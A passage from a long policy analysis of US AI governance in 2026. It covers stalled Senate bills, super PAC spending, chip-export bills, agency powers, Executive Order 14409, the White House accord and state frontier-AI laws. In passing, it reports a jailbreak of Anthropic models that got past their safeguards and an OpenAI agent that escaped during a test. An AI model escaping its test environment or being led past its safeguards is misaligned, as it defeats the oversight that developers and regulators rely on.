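Their opposition made a compromise politically riskier for Republicans, who would have to defend new regulation to their own supporters and might then see the president veto it. The talks still continued for a time. The day Trump made his remarks, Thune told reporters that Congress could set guardrails for the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. The negotiators never finished the Senate bill, so Trump never had to decide on it.

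Opponents of a new law have three serious arguments.

**Existing law is enough.** Fraud, hacking and negligence are already unlawful whether or not the wrongdoer uses AI. Prosecutors and courts can apply those laws to specific facts, while a new regulator would have to guess which technical practices will matter. Like the liability bills, though, this approach suits ordinary harms better than catastrophes. Hacking law is also hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer without anyone intending it to.

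**Rules written in alarm become outdated quickly.** Paul warned that an open-ended kill-switch mandate could reach search engines and the software that doctors use to check prescriptions. Congress also finds it hard to amend a law once companies and agencies have adapted to it, so an outdated compute threshold might stay in force for years. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared instead that the normal process might take three years to produce a framework, which would be too late. Kennedy's narrower bill partly met Paul's objection because it covered only advanced models, though it would still have depended on a good definition of "advanced".

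One argument against regulating AI is that it would help China. Johnson said in September that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China," according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. If the most capable systems bring military and economic power, even a short delay could matter. Gallego answered that a fully dangerous AI would not distinguish between Chinese and American victims. That is a good reason to want safeguards in both countries, but it does not show that American rules would lead China to adopt its own. The strength of Johnson's argument also depends on the rule, since a ban on training would delay American developers far more than a duty to report incidents.

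### What did the companies lobby for?

The largest developers also wanted some federal legislation. In June, the day after Trump signed an order on voluntary model reviews, Sam Altman toured Congress with an OpenAI plan that included mandatory reviews. Companies were growing impatient with the increasing number of state laws and wanted Congress to set a national standard.

This made a bill easier to discuss but didn't necessarily help it pass. Semafor reported that Republicans who distrust the industry, such as Hawley, were reluctant to give AI companies anything that looked like a win. Support from OpenAI could therefore lose votes for a bill as well as gain them.

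The industry was more openly divided in the elections. Much of its money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light national rules, began with $140 million in commitments. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, has money from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Guardrails Alliance opposes candidates the AI industry supports.

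| Network | Spending in the 2026 elections | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still undecided at the time of the count |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance | More than $2.3 million in two races | Both candidates it opposed lost, and the one it supported won |

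The first two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The third combines figures from Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. The Intercept's analysis, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributed a change in the groups' tactics to a backlash from both parties.

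Several of Leading the Future's riskier bets failed. Its Republican arm and a closely linked committee together spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina. The Republican arm also spent more than $500,000 on each of two losing House candidates, one in Montana and one in North Carolina. Several Republicans whom Public First supported through an affiliated committee also lost. One who won was Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

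The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost in June. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, argued that Leading the Future wanted to scare legislators away from AI safety altogether.

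Bores' defeat might have had that effect, but it also caused trouble for his opponents. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. Two other politicians who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reported that Rutinel had made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign.

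Campaign spending also did not guarantee a politician's agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, but he then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

None of this shows that super PACs stopped the Senate talks. But donors who want to block a law have an easier task than those who want to pass one, because they need to win at only one stage of the legislative process. A few friendly senators could delay or weaken a bill without publicly voting against AI safety.

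### What Congress did pass

Cruz and Klobuchar had already written one AI-related law together, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate passed the act unanimously, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

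The Take It Down Act dealt with a harm that had already happened to identifiable people, many of them teenagers. It gave platforms specific duties and deadlines. Melania Trump campaigned for it, so Republicans knew the White House would welcome it. It also placed almost no requirements on the developers of frontier models.

Congress has passed other AI measures as part of the NDAA, the yearly defence bill. The act for fiscal year 2019 set up a national commission on AI and security. The 2021 act coordinated federal AI research and required the government's standards agency to write voluntary guidance for companies on managing AI risks. Trump vetoed that act for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him. The 2026 act ordered the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. These provisions gave tasks to the government but imposed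 no safety duties on private developers.

The chip-export bills of late 2026 go further, because they would restrict what companies can sell. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, describes three that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the next NDAA:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
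- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for tracking their location or checking inventories.
- The Match Act would tighten limits on chip-making equipment and have American officials seek allies' cooperation before imposing controls on foreign companies.

Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. The bills are not yet law, but Congress has passed an NDAA every year for half a century.

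In 2025, Congress left a similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, out of the final defence bill. The act, sponsored by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with the White House's support. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

A year later, Banks tried again with the AI Overwatch Act, using the same legislative vehicle. By then Nvidia had lost much of its influence. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reported that Johnson now saw a growing consensus for restrictions and that Thune thought them highly probable. Republicans also had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over.

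| Measure | Finished text? | White House position | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes | In favour | Law since May 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | Yes | Supported its removal | Dropped from the defence bill in 2025 |
| Energy permitting law | Yes | In favour | Law since 3 December 2026 |
| Three chip bills | Yes | Trump has backed keeping Blackwell chips from China | Cleared for the defence bill |
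| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's safety bill | No | Trump thought existing powers adequate | Stalled in September 2026 |

The comparison suggests that a bill needs a finished text to pass, but that a text alone is not enough. The GAIN AI Act had a finished text and still failed when a powerful company and the White House opposed it. The safety bill had no text and lacked the president's support.

Supporters of the chip bills can also use the China argument by presenting regulation as a way to stay ahead. Opponents reply that shutting Nvidia out of China would give the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market. Still, a Republican can explain a vote for the chip bills to voters as being tough on China. A vote for mandatory safety tests is harder to explain to them because it means accepting limits on American companies.

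The permitting law combined faster construction with a promise that data centres would pay for the extra electricity they need. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026) quoted Trump calling "bipartisan" perhaps the most important word to describe it. He has therefore been willing to share credit with Democrats for AI-related legislation when it also helps the industry build.

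### What changes in January 2027?

Democrats will choose which bills get hearings and votes, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep AI bills off the House floor. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Her framework would require developers to promptly report serious incidents, including loss of control over AI agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Democrats will also no longer have a reason to wait for an election.

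Senators have not agreed on who should write the bill. John Hickenlooper of Colorado has proposed that the Senate set up a select committee specifically for AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland favours a joint committee, with members from both chambers. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and that Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea. Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense."

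A single committee could spare developers from answering to several chairs with different bills, and its members would have time to learn the subject. But Congress would first have to decide what powers to give it. A select committee that could only investigate would have to hand its conclusions to the existing committees, much as the Senate's working group did in 2024. Van Hollen lost the vote for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a position on a joint committee, according to Lau and colleagues.

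*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that Schumer's private forums contributed to the failure of earlier bills because the press and the public could not follow the debate. Public hearings would leave a record that voters could use, but they would not be enough by themselves. Hawley and Blumenthal's public hearing in 2023 also failed to produce a law.

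Even with a majority, Democrats will need four Republican votes to end a filibuster. Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy would be exactly enough, and each has worked on an AI safety bill, but they have backed three different bills. Cruz and Thune will also be in the minority, so they can expect less influence over the text and may want more in return for their votes.

Trump's veto is the largest obstacle remaining after the election. Democrats could try to get around it by attaching safety standards to a bill he needs. Government funding expires after 11 December, and negotiators have discussed an extension into late March. If they agree on that date, Democrats could try this early in the new Congress, at its first funding deadline, but they would risk sharing the blame for a shutdown if Trump refused to sign.

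## What can federal agencies do without a new law?

Federal agencies can already test the AI models that companies choose to share, write voluntary standards, secure the government's own computers and prosecute people who use AI to commit crimes. None has standing power to approve a frontier model before its release. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to push two Anthropic models off the market. That gave President Trump one forceful precedent when he called existing authorities adequate in September.

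### What each agency may do

| Agency | What it can do now | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including CAISI | Evaluate models and write voluntary standards | Cannot demand access to a model or punish a developer |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Run classified tests of models' hacking abilities | Needs developers to hand their models over |
| Energy Department | Do research and joint testing with companies | Has no general duty to test frontier models |
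| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Order civilian federal agencies to fix security flaws | Cannot give such orders to AI developers |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices | Works case by case, usually after the harm |
| Commerce Department's export controls | Restrict foreign access to a model | Designed for threats from abroad |

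NIST is part of the Commerce Department, but it is not a regulator. A company can ignore a NIST standard unless a law or contract requires it to comply.

The Energy Department's work with AI companies has mostly been about science. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, as reported in insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025). Its security role grew on 5 June 2026, when Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. It directs the Energy Secretary, along with defence and intelligence officials, to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI. This help could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would go further by requiring the department to test advanced systems.

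The FTC enforces a general ban on deceiving consumers, so it could sue a company that advertised an independent safety audit it never had. This gives a voluntary promise some legal weight once a company makes it publicly. However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the president's AI task force, so he might have to decide whether to sue companies he is negotiating with.

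### One testing centre, three names

NIST founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute worked with more than 200 companies, universities and other partners on ways to measure AI risks. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let NIST test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting of the results.

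Biden's order also required companies to give the government safety data on advanced systems. Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The AI Safety Institute remained, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

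Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The renamed centre still evaluated models, signed voluntary agreements with developers and acted as the industry's main contact in government, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. But Lutnick narrowed its focus to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. He also gave it the new jobs of looking for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems and arguing against foreign regulation of American ones.

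In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre examine their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). So the testing that began under a Democratic president expanded under a Republican one.

The centre's leadership and openness fared less well. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the Commerce Department had hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre on an acting basis. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

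In the autumn the administration renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, as cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

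Critics fear that political appointees could change or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the centre could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen, but because the centre no longer publishes its reports, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had changed a result.

The centre gets $10 million a year. Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much, and the super PAC Leading the Future spent more than five times the centre's annual budget on the 2026 elections. The draft bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 proposed $100 million a year. The extra money would help the centre hire people who could otherwise work for the companies whose models it tests, but it would not by itself give the centre the right to see those models.

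### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. An earlier version would have given the government 90 days for each review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The final one gives it 30. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a process with four main steps:

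1. **Benchmarks.** The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist with cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether a model crosses the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. **Government access.** The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners.
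4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose organisations that will get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The developer can then release the model without government approval. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still take part.

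Other parts of the order deal with cyber defence. CISA had 30 days to issue directives to speed up the protection of civilian federal computers, and was to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year.

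The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking might never cross it. CAISI can examine biological risks under its own agreements, but those are also voluntary.

Keeping the benchmarks secret is reasonable because a public test of hacking ability could show attackers which techniques worked, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to check the result. The order also does not include criteria for trusted partners, so a water company that wanted early access would not know how to qualify.

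Democrat Don Beyer criticised the order because it would still let companies release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

### The models held back in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordering the company to suspend exports of its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models and to stop foreign nationals from using them. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) described the letter, which Reuters had seen. The administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could obtain the models and that someone could use them for cyberattacks.

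Anthropic responded by taking both models offline for everyone. The administration suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, and it also worried about a reported "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said Amodei had not cooperated in fixing the problem and that the administration had acted "reluctantly", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

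Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and the response excessive. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. But in a statement quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), it supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute.

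The dispute ended in technical negotiations. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown was able to go through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. By the end of June, Mythos was back online for a limited group of users.

The government was gentler with OpenAI. Two White House offices asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", the Miami Herald reported. About 20 customers were approved at first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July.

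The letter to Anthropic was an order. OpenAI received only a request, but it had good reason to agree because the government had just shut down a competitor's best products.

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argued that the administration had created the licensing regime it had just promised to avoid. The two actions may be legally compatible, though that would do little to reassure a developer planning a release. The ban on mandatory licences applies to one section of Executive Order 14409, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers.

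Members of both parties disliked the result. Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access. Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Trahan wanted more consistent rules and Sacks wanted fewer restrictions, but both were reacting to decisions the government had made without a published procedure.

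### The unpublished framework

The framework required by the June order could have supplied that procedure. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House presented it to companies the next day but did not plan to publish it.

Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the meeting, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

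Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people at the briefings. They told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A month later, another source told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Companies were still unsure who in government would review their models, and the framework had no standard for reporting incidents to the public.

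An informal definition can work when five or six companies build all the models that matter and their executives know the officials, but it is less fair to newcomers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers worried the framework would favour closed models with apparent government approval.

Leaving out open-weight models creates a different problem. A review before release would be especially useful for these models, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering including them.

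### The White House accord

On 29 September, two and a half weeks after the company leaders called for slower development, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, did not sign.

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

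- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

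The accord covers more dangers than Executive Order 14409. It also directly addresses the kind of accident that happened at Hugging Face, because its controls apply during training as well as after release. But it has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and praised the companies' "self-policing".

Each company also chooses its own auditor, and the accord has no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. Two companies could therefore both pass audits of very different quality. None of the four layers requires companies to publish the results or send them to the government.

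The original accord had no dates. On 3 December the administration met the companies and announced some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
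| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, but the dates make compliance with the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor.

Biden had obtained similar voluntary promises from AI companies in July and September 2023. AP reports that companies agreed under Biden to share details of their models with the new testing institute and to follow official guidelines on testing and transparency reports. The 2026 accord relies more on the companies' own auditors and boards. It is more specific about who inside a company is responsible for safety, but gives the government less to do. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role government testing would still have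 if companies hired their own evaluators.

Three months after the first promises, Biden issued an executive order that made some sharing of safety data compulsory. Trump's accord says only that it "may make sense to codify" its steps as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Under the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. An accord cannot protect safety cooperation from such suits, but Congress could do so by statute.

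### The Super Intelligence Force

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on the same day as the accord, directs the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. For now both terms cover the same technology, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for the far more capable systems that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban. An agency with "super intelligence" in its name may therefore be working on existing AI, such as chatbots.

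On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches. The White House could extend its work.

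Having one group in charge gives developers a clearer place to start and could spare them from dealing with several offices. In the first half of 2026, a company with a new model might have had to deal with the Commerce Department, the NSA and two White House offices. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told AP that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge makes model safety look like a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, and draws attention away from privacy and consumer protection.

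The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. It will pursue foreign agents, criminal organisations and fraudsters who exploit American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It is separate from the department's task force on state AI laws.

### Fast and flexible, or too easy to drop?

Agencies can act much faster than Congress. The administration went from a signed order to a finished framework in two months, while senators have been discussing frontier AI since 2023 without passing a law. Officials can also correct mistakes without finding 60 votes in the Senate, for example by changing the framework if leaving out open models proves dangerous.

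A voluntary system may also encourage developers to be honest about weaknesses. Telling a regulator about a weakness could supply evidence for a fine, so a developer might speak more freely to a testing centre that cannot punish it, especially if the centre can help fix the problem.

Companies have the least reason to cooperate when cooperation matters most. A developer might discover a dangerous ability a week before a launch that its investors expect. Sharing the model could delay the launch for a long time, while keeping quiet would break no federal rule on pre-release testing. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

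Defenders of the current approach can point to export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June. Export controls suited that case because officials suspected that people linked to China had accessed the company's model. They would be harder to use against an American company whose agent escaped during a test in the United States, as OpenAI's did in July. Executive Order 14409 might not have helped in that case either, since its review begins only when a developer is preparing to share a model with outside partners.

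Agencies' work is also easy to undo. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office, and CAISSI stopped publishing its reports without any change in the law. A later president could abandon the accord just as quickly. People who think it is too early for permanent rules may see that as an advantage, but it also gives companies a reason to hesitate before spending years building up a safety programme, and auditors a reason to hesitate before hiring staff.

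So far, no company has clearly refused to comply with the voluntary system. Anthropic complied in June, though it objected, OpenAI agreed to a staggered release, and all six signatories accepted the December dates. The accord provides no penalty for a signatory that has not hired an auditor by 31 December.

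## What have states, counties and cities done, and with whose votes?

California, New York and Illinois have laws that make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines for those that don't. Democrats control all three states, but some Republicans voted for each law, and the Illinois law passed the state House with no votes against it. A Republican's bill in Utah died after the White House opposed it. Cities and counties have mostly made rules for their own use of AI. California and Illinois forbid their own cities and counties to regulate catastrophic risk from frontier models.

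### California's veto and second attempt

California came close to enacting a stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered companies that spent $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one. According to CalMatters (2024), they would have had to test whether the model could help cause critical harm, such as a major cyberattack. The bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 15. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that Devon Mathis, a Republican who spoke for the bill in the Assembly, worried about failures of power grids and water systems.

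Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces part of the veto message, in which Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also accepted that California might have to regulate alone if Congress did nothing, but he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. He then convened a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

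The version of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, that the Senate passed in May 2025 protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing service for researchers and startups. Wiener added the safety duties in the Assembly. For a time they included yearly audits starting in 2030, a date the committee chose to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The bill passed in September without the audits. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as good for both innovation and public safety.

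SB 1047 would have required companies to test for particular dangers. SB 53 instead requires them to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The public can check what a company publishes, but each company decides how demanding its plan will be.

### What the three laws require

All three laws use the 10^26 threshold. They apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains. The New York column describes the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the Legislature.

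| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
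| Independent audit | No | Accounts differ | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, with an anonymous channel inside the company | Protected, according to Mondaq | Protected, with an anonymous channel and monthly updates |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's incident deadlines come from an analysis by the California Legislature, and its maximum fine from BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.

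The states differ mainly in their audit rules. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster) calls Illinois the first state to require audits. But *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that New York requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says New York "initially passed" a similar rule, which may explain the disagreement. California passed a separate law on AI auditors in October 2026.

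The audit in the Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, closely resembles the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit, including its rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The auditor must have access to people with technical experience in frontier safety. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

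The auditor checks only whether the developer has followed its own plan and the law's other disclosure rules, so a developer with a weak plan could pass. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects more broadly that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. New York nearly had such a rule. The bill its Legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's changes removed that ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million.

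The best argument for the weaker version is that nobody yet knows how to write a good general safety standard for frontier models. A published plan at least lets outsiders compare companies, and a company that breaks its own promises can't argue that the state misunderstood the technology. The argument will be weaker if companies respond by promising less. Illinois partly guards against this by requiring a developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of making a material change to its plan.

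Illinois's law lists the same four kinds of incident as the FRONTIER Act but defines two of them more narrowly. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. California's law defines them the same way. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report a similar one under either law.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue. Only the state attorney general can seek a fine, and the law gives victims no new right to sue. Large developers must file a yearly statement with the state's emergency management agency and share the cost of running the programme, which gives Illinois a way to pay for enforcement.

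Illinois developers must file those statements from 1 January 2027, when the whistleblower rules also begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill delays only the safety plan and the audit until 2028, though National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives that year as the start of incident reporting.

Illinois also lets a developer meet a federal standard instead of the state's, but only after the state agency finds that the federal rules on incidents and audits are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rules would also be violating Illinois law. This lets companies avoid duplicate paperwork without the state having to repeal anything.

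Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states have about a fifth of the country's people but 40% of its AI market, WTOP News reported. A developer could write separate plans, but it is easier to write one that satisfies the strictest state. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed for all three laws. The company had endorsed the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing.

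### Who voted for these laws?

The final votes range from overwhelming support in both parties to a nearly party-line split. California and Illinois publish vote totals without a breakdown by party, so some of the party figures below are minimums. For example, Democrats hold 78 seats in the Illinois House, so at least 32 of the 110 votes for the bill came from Republicans.

| Law and chamber | Date | Vote | By party |
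|---|---|---|---|
| California Senate, narrower bill | May 2025 | 37–0 | At least 7 Republicans in favour |
| California Assembly | September 2025 | 59–7 | 55 Democrats and 4 Republicans in favour |
| California Senate, final bill | September 2025 | 29–8 | Totals consistent with a party-line vote |
| New York Senate | June 2025 | 58–1 | Democrats 37–1, Republicans 21–0 |
| New York Assembly | June 2025 | 119–22 | Democrats 95–0, Republicans 24–22 |
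| Illinois Senate | May 2026 | 52–5 | At least 12 Republicans in favour |
| Illinois House | May 2026 | 110–0 | At least 32 Republicans in favour |

**California's** law had the least Republican support. Both of its sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The 37–0 vote in May makes the law look more bipartisan than it was, because the bill did not yet require safety plans. The Assembly added that requirement later, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis for the final Senate vote.

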